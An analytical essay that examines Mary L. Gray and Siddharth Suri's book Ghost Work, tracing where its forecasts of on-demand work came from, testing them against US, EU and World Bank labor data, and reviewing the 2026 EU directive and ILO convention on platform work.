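# Siddharth Suri and Mary L. Gray's Forecasts of the Growth of On-Demand Work

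## What is ghost work, and why did Gray and Suri expect automation to produce more of it?

*Ghost Work: How to Stop Silicon Valley from Building a New Global Underclass* is a 2019 book by the anthropologist Mary L. Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri, both researchers at Microsoft. It is about on-demand work, meaning paid tasks or short projects that a worker takes up through a website or app, without a standing job. Gray and Suri (2019) argue that efforts to automate human labor always create new tasks for people, and that companies increasingly use on-demand workers for them. They expected 60 percent of today's global employment to become on-demand work by 2055 if current trends held.

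The book came out of five years of research that began in 2013. Gray had asked people at Microsoft who was labeling the data behind their AI systems, and some told her they would rather not know. For years, Suri had paid people online to take part in his experiments without learning anything about them. Their team conducted more than 200 interviews, collected tens of thousands of survey responses and ran dozens of behavioral experiments in the United States and India, the two countries with the largest pools of on-demand workers. They studied four platforms, which match workers with tasks, set the terms and handle payment. Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) is an open marketplace for small tasks, and the Universal Human Relevance System (UHRS) is Microsoft's in-house equivalent. LeadGenius, a start-up, finds sales contacts for other businesses. Amara, a nonprofit, captions and translates video.

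Gray and Suri say that comparing these four let them draw conclusions about the on-demand economy in general. That seems too broad, because all four deal in online tasks and not in work like driving or delivering meals. The study also looks closely at how people work on platforms rather than measuring how fast their number is growing.

### How a program hires a person

A company that uses MTurk can find workers through an API (application programming interface), a set of instructions through which one program calls on another, instead of through a manager. Most APIs only reach other software, but Amazon's lets a developer write code that posts a task, checks the answer and pays the person who gave it, so nobody at the company has to deal with that person.

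Gray and Suri illustrate ghost work with a scene in which a passenger they call Emily orders an Uber in Chicago. Her driver, Sam, shaved off his beard the night before. The selfie he took that morning for Uber's identity check doesn't match the photo on file, so the software suspends his account. Uber's system sends the two photos to CrowdFlower, a platform for small tasks, and Ayesha accepts the job at her kitchen table in Hyderabad. As a timer runs down on her screen, she compares the eyes and the dimples and clicks "okay," which restores Sam's account as he reaches the curb. CrowdFlower's system then pays another person to review Ayesha's answer. She gets her money within minutes if the answer passes, but otherwise she gets nothing and has no real way to complain.

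Gray and Suri partly imagined this scene. They had spent time with Ayesha and workers like her, but they write that they never watched anyone do this particular job. They estimate that one in every 100 Uber pickups in the United States requires it, or roughly 13,000 pickups a day.

### On-demand work and ghost work

Ghost work is Gray and Suri's name for on-demand work that companies hide from customers or undervalue. Sam and Ayesha both do on-demand work, but only Ayesha does ghost work. Emily knows she has a driver but doesn't know that Ayesha exists. *Ghost Work Reader's Guide*, Gray and Suri's companion to the book, defines ghost work as labor conditions that "fail to see or intentionally devalue people's collective contributions." Gray gave the journalist Karen Hao a narrower definition in *The AI gig economy is coming for you* (2019), saying that work run through an API becomes ghost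 work when it is sold as involving no humans. Both definitions depend on how a company treats and presents the work, not on the task, so captioning a video can be ghost work on one platform and a decent job on another.

On-demand work is therefore a much broader category than ghost work, and includes drivers, couriers, and freelance designers who know their clients by name. But Gray and Suri don't always distinguish the two. Early in the book they cite a 2016 survey by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, which found that roughly 20 million American adults had earned money from on-demand tasks in the previous year. Fourteen pages later they give the same 20 million as Pew's best estimate of the people "involved in ghost work." Matt Bodie, who reviewed the book for the legal site Jotwell, also noticed that they at times stretch the term to cover platform workers of all kinds,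 although it mainly describes the unseen people who support AI systems.

The slip affects how to read their forecasts, because the 60 percent figure is about on-demand work and so would include many people whom customers can see.

### The paradox of automation's last mile

Gray and Suri use "last mile" for the gap between what a computer can do and what a person can do. The paradox, they claim, is that each attempt to remove human labor creates new tasks that only people can do.

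Content moderation is Gray and Suri's main example. Nobody needed to screen billions of posts until the web became mainstream. Facebook, Twitter and Instagram then used software to remove what it could, but it couldn't settle cases such as sarcasm, slang, or an image that might show either a thumb or a penis. When Mitt Romney's phrase "binders full of women" rose quickly in Twitter's trending topics during the 2012 US presidential campaign, Twitter needed people to work out immediately whether the cause was a hack, a glitch or real interest.

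Cases like these go to people such as Joan, who judges flagged pictures on MTurk from home in Houston, or Kala, who does similar work on UHRS from her bedroom in Bangalore. Their answers settle the case at hand and also serve as training data, the labeled examples from which software learns to handle similar cases. As the software improves, the task disappears, and engineers give the workers something else that the software still gets wrong. Meanwhile, companies find new uses for AI, which bring hard cases of their own.

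Gray and Suri find the same pattern in the late 1800s, when the textile mills of Lowell, Massachusetts, paid farm families to make by hand the shirt flourishes that were too delicate for the factory floor. In *Databite No. 119*, a talk at the research institute Data & Society soon after the book came out, Gray said that machines did eventually attach the buttons and bows, though this kind of handwork could go on for generations. She also conceded that factories are a special case, because engineers can design the whole building around the machines and remove the people.

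That is a large concession, because the Lowell case then shows only that the last mile can be very long and that mill owners never treated the people working on it as permanent. The claim that the last mile has no end has to depend on some difference between making shirts and serving people.

Gray and Suri argue that service work is hard to automate fully because it is open-ended. The AI program AlphaGo could beat the world champion at the board game go because go has fixed rules and a clear winner. But nobody can list everything that makes a wedding venue the best one, couples disagree about it, and no training data exists for the right answer. Circumstances also change, as when tax law is revised or a hurricane hits. In The Verge's *How Silicon Valley’s successes are fueled by an underclass of ‘ghost workers’*, the technology writer Angela Chen asked Gray why better technology wouldn't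 automate the work completely. Gray replied that the tasks would change but people would still be needed. To think otherwise, she said, "means believing that language will never change, style will never change." She also thought AI would always struggle with some tasks, such as hearing the silent anger in a customer's voice or following speakers who switch between languages.

The point about change is the better of the two, because a changing world keeps producing unfamiliar cases however good the software gets, while the list of things software can't do yet can get shorter. But it doesn't establish how many people will be needed to handle those cases.

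### Three claims that need separate support

The paradox alone does not get anyone to 60 percent of global employment. Gray and Suri run together three claims:

- Automation keeps leaving tasks that only people can do.
- Companies will give those tasks to on-demand workers and not to employees.
- On-demand work will grow as a share of all employment.

Even if automation keeps leaving tasks for people, the total amount of human work could grow or shrink, and the paradox is consistent with both. Imagine a moderation system that handles 1 million posts a day and passes 10 percent of them to people, who make 100,000 judgments. If the software improves until it passes on only 1 percent, while traffic grows fivefold, people make 50,000 judgments a day. New hard cases still appear every day, as Gray and Suri predict, but people have half as much work. If traffic had grown twentyfold instead, their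 work would have doubled.

Gray and Suri were more open on this point in an earlier Harvard Business Review article, *The Humans Working Behind the AI Curtain* (2017), where they wrote that progress in AI brings "rapid creation and destruction of temporary labor markets." The net effect could be growth or decline. Even if on-demand work grows in absolute terms, its share of employment falls whenever other jobs grow faster.

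Leftover tasks also don't have to go to on-demand workers. The *Reader's Guide* includes a counterexample from Microsoft, Gray and Suri's own employer. In the late 1980s, Microsoft had temporary workers doing virtually the same tasks as its permanent staff for years at a time. The US tax authority decided that about 600 of the company's independent contractors should count as employees, and in 2000 roughly 8,000 "permatemps" won a $97 million settlement. The same task could come with either kind of contract, depending on the company and the law.

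### Why companies would choose on-demand workers

Timing is part of Gray and Suri's explanation. When a natural disaster sets off a burst of strange search terms, a search company needs human judgment immediately, but not a week later. Even a temp agency can't supply workers that quickly. An open platform always has someone awake, because a small core of regulars does most of the work while a much larger group comes and goes.

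Employers normally pay to recruit, train and retain people. Gray and Suri found that platforms mostly shift these costs to workers, who spend unpaid hours searching for tasks and working out instructions. Full-time employees who outsourced tasks told the researchers that they, too, ended up bearing costs and risks that the system was supposed to remove. A company that needs the same judgment made well every day might do better to hire an employee.

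Gray and Suri also describe contingent labor as a way companies have used for half a century to avoid bargaining with full-time staff and to avoid the laws that protect them. On a platform, the terms of service replace an employment contract. In her newspaper essay *Your job is about to get ‘taskified’*, Gray (2016) told the story of Riyaz Khan, who had worked on MTurk for three years from a small town in Andhra Pradesh, India. Amazon closed his account for an unspecified violation and told him that he had forfeited the two months' pay in it. He got his final payment six months later, without explanation. Some of the people he worked with never got theirs.

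Companies also need people who will accept such terms, and the fieldwork is strongest on why they do. Many workers compared the platforms with the service jobs open to them, which had low pay, long commutes and schedules that changed at short notice. Across the four platforms, 46 to 71 percent of workers said money was their main reason for doing the work. The rest mostly wanted experience, new skills, or control over their time.

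### The dismantling of full-time jobs

These reasons explain why a company might use on-demand workers for the odd jobs that AI leaves behind, but on-demand work would need a bigger source to take over a large share of employment. Gray and Suri expected companies to break up full-time professional jobs and buy the pieces as projects, which they called the "dismantling" of employment. Platforms such as Upwork and Catalant already sold larger projects in 2019, and Gray and Suri saw the same thing happening in software engineering, legal services, media and healthcare. They predicted that large companies with full-time, on-site employees would not last much longer.

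Gray made this point most forcefully in her interviews. She told Hao that companies no longer used contractors only to fill gaps around a full-time staff, and that the office job was about to disappear. She told Chen that companies could split up jobs such as writing, editing and design and distribute the work online, and warned that this could happen to anyone.

This route to growth hardly depends on the paradox. A company could split an accountant's job into gigs without using any AI. It could also give the accountant better software and keep her on salary. Gray skipped over that second possibility in her Data & Society talk. She cited an estimate that 38 percent of US jobs could be semi-automated by the 2030s and explained it as most office work turning into contract work. But an estimate of how much of a job a machine can do doesn't establish what kind of contract the person doing the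 rest will have. The five-year study offers little evidence about those contracts, since it mainly followed people who were already working or hiring on platforms, not firms deciding what to do with their office staff.

### Good work or bad work

Gray and Suri call the spread of on-demand work "neither inherently good nor bad," and their interviews support this. Kumuda, a mother of two in Chennai, made about $350 a month, mostly on MTurk, and became the highest earner in her town. Joan made roughly $40 in a ten-hour day on the same platform. Only 4 percent of MTurk workers earned more than $7.25 an hour, the US federal minimum wage.

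Working conditions depended largely on how a company designed its platform. LeadGenius set a minimum wage and regular hours, paired new workers with mentors, and promoted some of them into full-time jobs. Amara let people choose between paid and volunteer work. Both companies encouraged workers to collaborate, while workers on MTurk had to organize any collaboration themselves.

The rest depended on law. Gray and Suri wanted a safety net that doesn't depend on having one employer, penalties for companies that fail to pay, and reputations that workers can carry from one platform to the next. Gray told The Verge that the existing legal categories of employment no longer worked, and that companies should supply a baseline of provisions to everyone of working age. She also made a business case for universal health care, arguing that people can only move in and out of project work if they don't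 lose their coverage each time. Bodie, a sympathetic reader, found the book's legal discussion frustratingly thin. He wrote in Jotwell that Gray and Suri call for a new definition of employment but say little about it except that it shouldn't center on full-time work.

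## Which forecasts did the book make, and where did the numbers come from?

Gray and Suri give four forecasts about the future of work, three of them taken from other reports. The estimate that technology could dismantle 38 percent of US jobs comes from *Will robots steal our jobs?* (2017), part of an economic outlook by the accounting and consulting firm PwC. The $2.7 trillion that white-collar on-demand work would add to global GDP goes back to *A Labor Market That Works* (2015), a report by the McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm. The $25 billion market comes from a World Bank study, *The Global Opportunity in Online Outsourcing* (2015). The origin of the forecast for 2055 is less clear, but Gray and Suri seem to have extrapolated it themselves from a count in another McKinsey report, *Independent Work* (2016).

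| Gray and Suri's forecast | Due | Source | What the source measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology could "dismantle and semi-automate" 38% of US jobs | Early 2030s | PwC | US jobs potentially at high risk of automation |
| White-collar on-demand work adds $2.7 trillion to global GDP | 2025 | McKinsey Global Institute | Possible gains from all websites that connect people with work, including job boards |
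| The professional on-demand market reaches $25 billion a year | 2020 | World Bank | The market for online outsourcing |
| 60% of today's global employment becomes on-demand gig work | 2055 | Gray and Suri, citing *Independent Work* | People doing independent work in 2016 |

### The 38 percent of US jobs

PwC estimated that 38 percent of US jobs "could potentially be at high risk of automation by the early 2030s." This is an estimate of exposure to automation. A job at high risk might disappear, it might survive because the machines cost too much, or the employer might give the same person different duties. None of these outcomes turns the job into a set of gigs. Gray and Suri's own word, "dismantle," adds their theory of what companies will do next.

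PwC's more detailed figures, which cover the UK, don't fit that theory well. PwC put up to 30 percent of UK jobs at high risk, with the highest shares in transportation and storage (56 percent), manufacturing (46 percent) and wholesale and retail (44 percent). The share in health and social work was only 17 percent. Education made the biggest difference for individual workers. The risk was as high as 46 percent for people with no qualifications beyond the exams British pupils take at 16, but only about 12 percent for graduates.

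In PwC's breakdown, drivers, factory workers and shop assistants were among the most exposed to automation, but Gray had office workers in mind when she cited the 38 percent. The graduates whose professional jobs Gray and Suri expected companies to break up were among the least exposed.

The early 2030s are still some years away, and the estimate will be hard to check even then, because a job can be at high risk of automation in 2033 and still exist.

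### The two forecasts already due

Gray and Suri write that "professional, white-collar information service work" on on-demand platforms would add $2.7 trillion, or 2 percent, to global GDP by 2025. That was the McKinsey Global Institute's estimate for a much wider group of websites, those that connect people with work of any kind. They included Uber and Upwork, but also Monster.com and LinkedIn, which match résumés with job postings from traditional employers. If a nurse found a permanent hospital job through LinkedIn six weeks sooner than she otherwise would have, her extra six weeks of work would be the kind of gain McKinsey had in mind, but it would have nothing to do with on-demand work. McKinsey noted that hundreds of millions of people already used these services, many times the number of on-demand workers in any count that Gray and Suri cite.

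The source doesn't support the book's wording, because part of the $2.7 trillion would have come from filling ordinary jobs faster, which is nearly the opposite of dismantling them. Another part did concern on-demand work.

GDP statistics can't confirm or refute McKinsey's estimate, even now that 2025 has passed. The firm estimated how much larger the world economy could be with these platforms than without them, and nobody can observe a 2025 without LinkedIn and Uber. An economist could model the difference, but the answer would depend heavily on the model's assumptions.

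The $25 billion forecast is closer to its source. The World Bank study covers online outsourcing, which is largely what Gray and Suri mean by a professional on-demand market "delivered through platforms like those we've studied." Panos Ipeirotis, who co-wrote the study, had also published research on MTurk.

It is also easier to test in principle, because someone could add up what clients paid for online work in 2020. But any total would be partly guesswork, because Amazon doesn't publish MTurk's sales, and payments through UHRS, Microsoft's internal system, don't show up as sales to outside clients. The total would also have to leave out rides and food deliveries, because a large figure for the whole gig economy would be weak evidence that the professional online part had reached $25 billion.

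The two figures are hard to reconcile. Gray and Suri apply both to professional work sold through on-demand platforms, one on page x of the book and the other on page 168, yet $2.7 trillion is 108 times $25 billion. A market worth $25 billion in 2020 would have had to grow by about 155 percent a year to reach $2.7 trillion in 2025. Revenue and GDP gains are different quantities, and a business can get more value from a task than it pays for it, but not usually a hundred times more. The gap more likely exists because the $2.7 trillion was never an estimate of this market.

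### How Gray and Suri got to 2055

Gray and Suri explain the 60 percent forecast in only a few lines of the *Reader's Guide*, referring to page 169 of the book. They say a 2016 study found that around 25 million people in the United States and Europe did some on-demand gig work online. They point out that this type of job didn't exist before the early 2000s. Then they write that "at this rate of growth," and with contract staffing and temp agencies also growing as they have been, 60 percent of the world's present jobs will probably be "converted" into on-demand gigs by 2055.

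The study they cite is McKinsey's *Independent Work*. McKinsey defines independent work as autonomous, short-term work paid by the task, assignment or sale. According to *What the rise of Uber says about the gig economy today*, McKinsey's summary of the study, the researchers surveyed 8,000 people in six countries and estimated that 162 million people in the United States and 15 EU countries worked independently, some for their main income and others to supplement it. About 15 percent of them, or roughly 24 million, had used a digital platform, which is presumably the source of the 25 million figure.

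But those 24 million include people who sell goods or rent out a spare bedroom on Airbnb, although Gray and Suri describe the 25 million as people "accepting project-driven tasks from companies." They also call the figure "25 million job opportunities," when it is a count of people, many of whom were only earning a little extra money.

Other US counts that Gray and Suri cite differ by a factor of up to 16, which shows how uncertain the starting point is. Pew's survey gave roughly 20 million. If that and the starting figure measured the same thing, Europe would have had only about 5 million on-demand workers, despite its larger population. The JPMorgan Chase Institute counted 10.73 million US adults who had done a platform job at least once between 2015 and 2016. The Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank, estimated 1.25 million to 2.5 million, although Gray and Suri object that it assumed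 ride-hailing made up most gig work.

There is a bigger problem with "this rate of growth." One count in one year doesn't give a rate. Suppose, generously, that on-demand work went from nothing in 2006 to 25 million people in 2016. That is 2.5 million more people each year. Another 39 years at the same pace would bring the total to about 122 million, or less than 4 percent of today's jobs. To get anywhere near 60 percent, the growth has to compound, with each year's increase larger than the last. The JPMorgan report was a reason to doubt that it would, since its full title is *The Online Platform Economy: Has Growth Peaked?*

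The trend in contract and temp work doesn't give a clear answer either. Gray and Suri cite the labor economists Lawrence Katz and Alan Krueger, who estimated that alternative work arrangements rose from 10 to 16 percent of US employment in about a decade. In US statistics, this category covers independent contractors, on-call workers, temp agency workers and contract-company workers. If the share kept rising by six percentage points a decade, it would reach 40 percent in 2055. If it kept growing by 60 percent a decade, it would reach 105 percent, which is impossible. A forecaster could get almost any number between these by choosing a different curve.

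The rise was also in doubt when the book came out. Gray and Suri report that a government survey in May 2017 put the figure at 10.1 percent. They argue that the survey missed people who did gigs on top of a main job, which is a fair objection to its estimate of the level. But if the share of main jobs was about 10 percent at both the start and the end of the period, there was no trend to extrapolate.

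### A possible mix-up between two McKinsey reports

The year 2055 is an odd choice, because forecasters tend to pick round dates such as 2050, and nothing about 25 million workers in 2016 leads to 2055 in particular. Another McKinsey report contains both of the forecast's numbers, but with different meanings.

That report, *A Future That Works* (2017), is about automation. In it, McKinsey estimated that in about 60 percent of occupations, machines could do at least 30 percent of the activities, and that they could take over half of today's work activities by 2055, give or take 20 years. Gray and Suri list the report in their bibliography under a longer title, *Harnessing Automation for a Future That Works*, directly above *Independent Work*. James Manyika is the first author of both.

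A likely explanation is that Gray and Suri took the 60 percent and the year 2055 from the automation report and combined them with the count of gig workers from *Independent Work*. The evidence is circumstantial. The *Reader's Guide* cites only *Independent Work* for the forecast, and the bibliography lists the automation report without showing where they used it. They might also have calculated the 60 percent themselves.

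Still, a mix-up would fit with how Gray and Suri handled PwC's estimate, which was about automation but which they also presented as a number about the breakup of jobs. The *Guide*'s list of statistics has other slips. Gray and Suri give Pew's result as 8 percent of working-age adults and then restate it as about 12 in every 100. They also credit the Bureau of Labor Statistics with the finding that 31 percent of the US workforce does some alternative work, but in the book they attribute it to the Government Accountability Office.

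If this explanation is right, McKinsey's research gives the 2055 forecast almost no support, because it dealt with what work machines could do, not with how companies would hire people for the remaining work. McKinsey also estimated a range, from 2035 to 2075, while Gray and Suri gave a single date.

The forecast could still come true for other reasons. The word "converted" means the forecast depends mainly on companies dismantling full-time jobs, and much less on the new tasks that automation leaves behind.

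### What the forecast would require

Whatever its origin, the forecast implies a definite amount of growth. The world has roughly 3.3 billion jobs, and 60 percent of them is about 2 billion. If on-demand work started from 25 million people in 2016 and grew at a constant annual rate *g* for 39 years, then:

25 million × (1 + *g*)³⁹ ≈ 2 billion

This gives a *g* of about 0.12, or 12 percent a year. At that rate the number of workers doubles roughly every six years.

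| Year | On-demand workers | Share of 3.3 billion jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 25 million | 0.8% |
| 2026 | 77 million | 2.3% |
| 2036 | 235 million | 7% |
| 2046 | 720 million | 22% |
| 2055 | 2 billion | 60% |

Gray and Suri gave only a starting count and an end point, so this path is a reconstruction. About half of the conversion happens in the last six years of the path, so a small number of on-demand workers in 2026 is compatible with the forecast as long as the number has been growing fast enough.

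A constant rate is also a lenient assumption. New ways of working usually spread along an S-shaped curve, quickly at first and then more slowly as the easy cases run out. If on-demand work followed a standard S-curve with all employment as its ceiling, it would need to grow by about 14 percent a year at first and would reach about 95 million people in 2026.

The required growth rate also depends on the starting point. The target is global, but the 25 million covers only the United States and Europe. It leaves out India, where Gray and Suri did much of their fieldwork. If the true worldwide figure in 2016 was 100 million, growth of 8 percent a year would reach the target, with a total of about 215 million in 2026. If half of McKinsey's platform users were selling goods or renting out rooms, the starting figure for the United States and Europe would be about 12 million, and the required rate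 would rise to 14 percent.

Gray and Suri also counted contract staffing and temp agencies, which would make the base larger and the required growth slower. If the base were all 162 million of McKinsey's independent workers, it would have to grow by between 6 and 7 percent a year. McKinsey's *What is the gig economy?* (2023) gives independent workers' share of the US workforce as 27 percent in 2016 and 36 percent in 2022, a rise of about 5 percent a year, although the two figures come from separate pieces of research. But a broader base also changes what the forecast is about, because it includes people who don't get tasks through an app, such as a temp who spends a year in the same office or a self-employed plumber who gets his customers by word of mouth. If people like these count toward the 60 percent, the forecast could come true without platforms taking over much work.

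Some readers have overstated the forecast. One 2019 review restated it as 60 percent of jobs becoming ghost work, which would mean companies hid or undervalued the work of about 2 billion people. Gray and Suri gave no percentage for hidden labor. They warned only, in the introduction, that the work of "hundreds of millions of people" could become invisible.

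## Has on-demand work grown since 2019 as they expected?

On-demand work has probably grown since the mid-2010s, but the evidence suggests it has grown too slowly to meet the forecast. In the United States, the share of workers whose main job is contract, on-call or temp work was the same in 2023 as in 2017. Worldwide estimates suggest faster growth, but the later ones cover more people than the earlier ones.

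### Why the book's counts differ so much

Gray and Suri cite US figures ranging from 0.5 to 31 percent. The rise to 16 percent comes from Katz and Krueger's *The Rise and Nature of Alternative Work Arrangements in the United States* (2019), first circulated in 2016.

| Source | Result | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Pew | 8% of adults, about 20 million | Anyone who earned money from on-demand tasks in the past year |
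| JPMorgan Chase Institute | 4.3% of adults, 10.73 million | Anyone who did a platform job at least once between 2015 and 2016 |
| Economic Policy Institute | 0.5–1% of working adults, 1.25–2.5 million | On-demand workers, estimated from a study of Uber drivers |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | 10.1% of workers in 2017 | People whose main job is an alternative work arrangement |
| Katz and Krueger | From 10% to 16% of workers, 2005–2015 | The same group |
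| Government Accountability Office | At least 31% of workers | Anyone who does some form of alternative work, including freelancing |

The length of the period a survey asks about greatly affects how many workers it finds. Suppose 12 people each drive for Uber for a different month of the year. A survey about the past year would find 12 drivers, but a survey about the past week would usually find one. Pew asked about the past year, so it counted many people who had tried a platform briefly.

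The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts only the job at which a person worked the most hours, according to the Gig Economy Data Hub's *Contingent Worker Supplement*. It leaves out a nurse's Saturday grocery deliveries but includes a self-employed plumber's work. The 10.1 percent and the 16 percent therefore don't measure on-demand work.

The Economic Policy Institute's figure also has a problem, at least as Gray and Suri report it. If 1.25 million people are 0.5 percent of working adults, the United States had 250 million working adults, roughly its whole adult population. Only about 150 million people had jobs, so 0.5 to 1 percent of them would be 0.75 to 1.5 million.

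A better estimate of on-demand work alone comes from two questions the Bureau added to its 2017 survey, about work people get through a website or app. Katz and Krueger (2019), in *Understanding Trends in Alternative Work Arrangements in the United States*, report that the Bureau judged more than two-thirds of the "yes" answers to be mistakes. After it corrected them, 1 percent of the workforce had done this kind of work in the survey week. Katz and Krueger's own survey and a study of bank records gave similar figures. So in the mid-2010s about one American worker in 100 did on-demand work in a given week, though several times as many did some over a year.

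### What the 10.1 percent measures

Gray and Suri write that 10.1 percent of US workers "work without an explicit or implicit long-term employment contract." That wording is close to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' definition of a different group, contingent workers, who don't expect their jobs to last. The Bureau's *Contingent and Alternative Employment Arrangements* (2024) puts contingent workers at 3.8 percent of the workforce in 2017.

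The two groups overlap only partly. A freelance accountant who has had the same clients for 15 years is in an alternative arrangement, but her work isn't contingent. A teacher hired directly by a school for one year is a contingent worker but isn't in an alternative arrangement. In 2023, 90.2 percent of workers in alternative arrangements were not contingent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people with alternative and traditional work arrangements by contingent status*. Gray and Suri's wording makes insecure work sound more than twice as common as the Bureau found it to be.

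### Katz and Krueger revise their result

The rise from 10 to 16 percent was the book's best evidence that standard employment in the US was already declining. Gray and Suri add that this rise accounted for all net job growth in the previous decade. But in *Understanding Trends*, Katz and Krueger cut their estimate of the rise from five percentage points to between one and two.

Katz and Krueger's comparison was flawed because it used two different surveys. The 2005 figure came from the Bureau, which had no funding to repeat its survey in 2015, so they put nearly the same questions to 2,194 members of an online panel run by the research organization RAND. About 13 percent of the panel had more than one job, compared with 5 percent in the government's main household survey, and people with several jobs are more likely to do alternative work. Correcting for this difference alone lowered the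 2015 figure from 15.8 to 13.7 percent.

Two other differences mattered. Everyone on the panel answered for themselves, whereas about half the answers in the Bureau's survey come from someone else in the household, who may not know exactly how the worker is paid. Unemployment was higher in late 2015 than in May 2017, when the Bureau ran its next survey, and more people may take contract work when ordinary jobs are scarce.

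A rise of one or two points per decade would take the share from 10 percent in 2017 to between 14 and 18 percent in 2055. That rise would account for only part of the job growth that Gray and Suri attributed to it.

Tax and survey data disagree about whether self-employment grew, a discrepancy that Katz and Krueger left unresolved and that partly supports Gray and Suri. Filings of Schedule C, the tax form for income from one's own unincorporated business, rose from 12.9 percent of employment in 2000 to 16.6 percent in 2016. Over the same years, the share of people who told surveyors that they were self-employed in this way fell from 7.5 to 6.3 percent. Much of the rise in self-employment income came from people with small amounts of it, who seem to have been supplementing other earnings. Katz and Krueger also questioned workers on MTurk and found that the government's standard question about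 second jobs misses many of them.

Gray and Suri were therefore right that official surveys miss a lot of gig work. But growth in the number of people with side earnings is weak evidence that companies are dismantling full-time jobs, since many of those people may still have one.

### US main jobs since 2017

The Bureau of Labor Statistics repeated its survey in July 2023 using the same definitions as in 2017, so the two years can be compared. The shares of employment below count main jobs only.

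| Arrangement | 2005 | 2017 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent contractors | 7.4% | 6.9% | 7.4% |
| On-call workers | 1.8% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Temp agency workers | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Contract-company workers | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| All alternative arrangements | 10.7% | 10.1% | 10.1% |

This is the most direct test so far of the claim that companies would break up permanent jobs. If a publisher dismissed its designers and bought their work project by project, designers who made a living that way should appear in the first row. The share of independent contractors rose by half a percentage point after 2017, but only back to its 2005 level. The share of contingent jobs rose by the same amount, from 3.8 to 4.3 percent, still below the 4.9 percent of 1995.

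The temp agency figure fits the forecast worst. Gray and Suri assumed that contract staffing and temp agencies would keep growing, but the share of workers at temp agencies fell by a third, and the share at contract companies slipped too.

Still, on-demand work could have grown rapidly while the total stayed flat, because it was such a small part of the total. If it made up 1 percent of employment in 2017 and then grew by 12 percent a year, the rate that would lead to 60 percent in 2055, it would have reached only about 2 percent by mid-2023. The extra percentage point could consist of second jobs, which the 10.1 percent leaves out, or a decline in ordinary freelancing could have offset it. The survey is also more than three years old, so it doesn't cover what companies have done with office jobs since AI became much more capable.

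### Online tasks

The Online Labour Index measures online work separately by tracking the projects and tasks that clients post on large platforms. It rose by 41 percent between 2016 and early 2023, or about 5 percent a year. At 12 percent a year, it would have more than doubled.

The index covers the kind of work that Gray and Suri studied and excludes the drivers and couriers who make up much of the gig economy. But it counts postings rather than workers, and a posting can be for a single logo or a year of programming. It also omits tasks on companies' internal systems, such as Microsoft's UHRS. If clients moved work from open marketplaces to private ones, as they may have done with AI training, the index would understate the growth.

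### The worldwide totals

In 2023 the World Bank estimated the number of online gig workers in the world at 154 million by one method and 435 million by another. The higher figure is about 12 percent of the global labor force, a fifth of the forecast 60 percent.

The World Bank's 2023 estimates of 154 million and 435 million people can't be used to measure growth, because the Bank had no earlier estimate made in the same way. Gray and Suri started from about 25 million people in the United States and Europe. To reach the World Bank's figures by 2023, that number would have had to grow by about 30 percent a year for the lower one and 50 percent a year for the higher one. The Online Labour Index rose by 41 percent over the whole period. Most of the difference must therefore come from adding the rest of the world, including India, and from counting more loosely.

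The gap between the two estimates is also a reason to be cautious about checking the forecast against a headcount. The higher estimate is 2.8 times the lower one, and on-demand work would take about nine years to grow that much at 12 percent a year. The uncertainty about a single year is therefore larger than all the growth the forecast implies between 2016 and 2023. Even the lower estimate exceeds the 77 million on-demand workers the forecast implies for 2026, but that figure is projected from a count of only two regions.

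European figures have a similar weakness. *A window of opportunity at risk*, an article on German platform law, gives the EU institutions' figure as more than 28 million platform workers. By December 2026 the usual number was 43 million, which appears in Simet and Bacciarelli's *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (2026). That increase may never have happened. The law firm Linklaters, in *EU* (2024), wrote that the sector was "expected to encompass over 42 million workers by next year," so the 43 million looks like an old projection now quoted as a count. If so, it can't confirm Suri and Gray's forecasts.

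The European total may also include people who rent out property, as McKinsey's did. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), a Hungarian news report, gives Airbnb as an example alongside Uber and the ride-hailing company Bolt.

### Has the law caught up?

Gray and Suri thought on-demand work would spread partly because employment law did not cover it. Two new sets of rules address this gap, but both came too late to have had much effect on the counts so far.

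The EU adopted its Platform Work Directive in 2024 and gave member states until December 2, 2026 to write it into national law. Simet and Bacciarelli explain that people whose work is controlled by a platform are presumed to be its employees unless the company proves otherwise. Only a human may decide to suspend or fire a worker. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, Haász reports. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* that unions warn some of the other countries plan to weaken their existing labor laws.

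Even if every platform complied with the directive, most platform workers would keep their current status, because the European Commission estimates that platforms misclassify about one in five of them as independent contractors. Reclassifying that fifth could slow the growth that Gray and Suri predicted, since a courier whom a platform has to employ has a standing job and no longer counts toward the 60 percent. The directive applies only to work done inside the EU, so it would not help Ayesha, who checks drivers' photos from Hyderabad.

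The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency that sets labor standards, has a wider reach. In June 2026 its annual conference adopted Convention No. 193, the first binding international standard for platform work, by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions. The convention covers online tasks as well as driving and delivery, and it protects the self-employed. The labor law scholar Valerio De Stefano assisted the workers' side in the negotiations. In *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, De Stefano (2026) stresses that a contract calling someone self-employed can't settle whether they are, because Article 9 requires governments to look mainly at the facts of the work.

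Under the convention, a worker like Riyaz Khan, one of Gray's cases, whose MTurk account Amazon closed for an unspecified violation, could demand a written explanation and have a person review the decision. But the convention does not include the EU's presumption of employment, and it guarantees at least the minimum wage only to employees. Jeffrey Vogt, a lawyer at the Solidarity Center, a workers' rights organization, calls this the major compromise in the text.

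The convention needs two ratifications to enter into force, and it binds only the countries that ratify it. In September 2026, unions in Mauritius were still urging their government to ratify it, according to *Mauritius*, a report by BWI, an international federation of construction unions. The government of the United States, where Gray and Suri did half of their fieldwork, was one of only two that voted against the convention, Vogt notes.

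The legal gap therefore remains for most on-demand workers, which makes the flat US figures harder to reconcile with the forecast. From 2005 to 2023, American companies could save money by replacing employees with contractors, and platforms made contractors much easier to find. Yet the share of people whose main job was contract, on-call or temp work was slightly lower in 2023 than in 2005. Whatever keeps companies hiring employees, such as the cost of training new people or the need for someone who knows the business, has so far been about as strong as the incentive to avoid employment law.

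## Has better AI created more human data work or replaced it?

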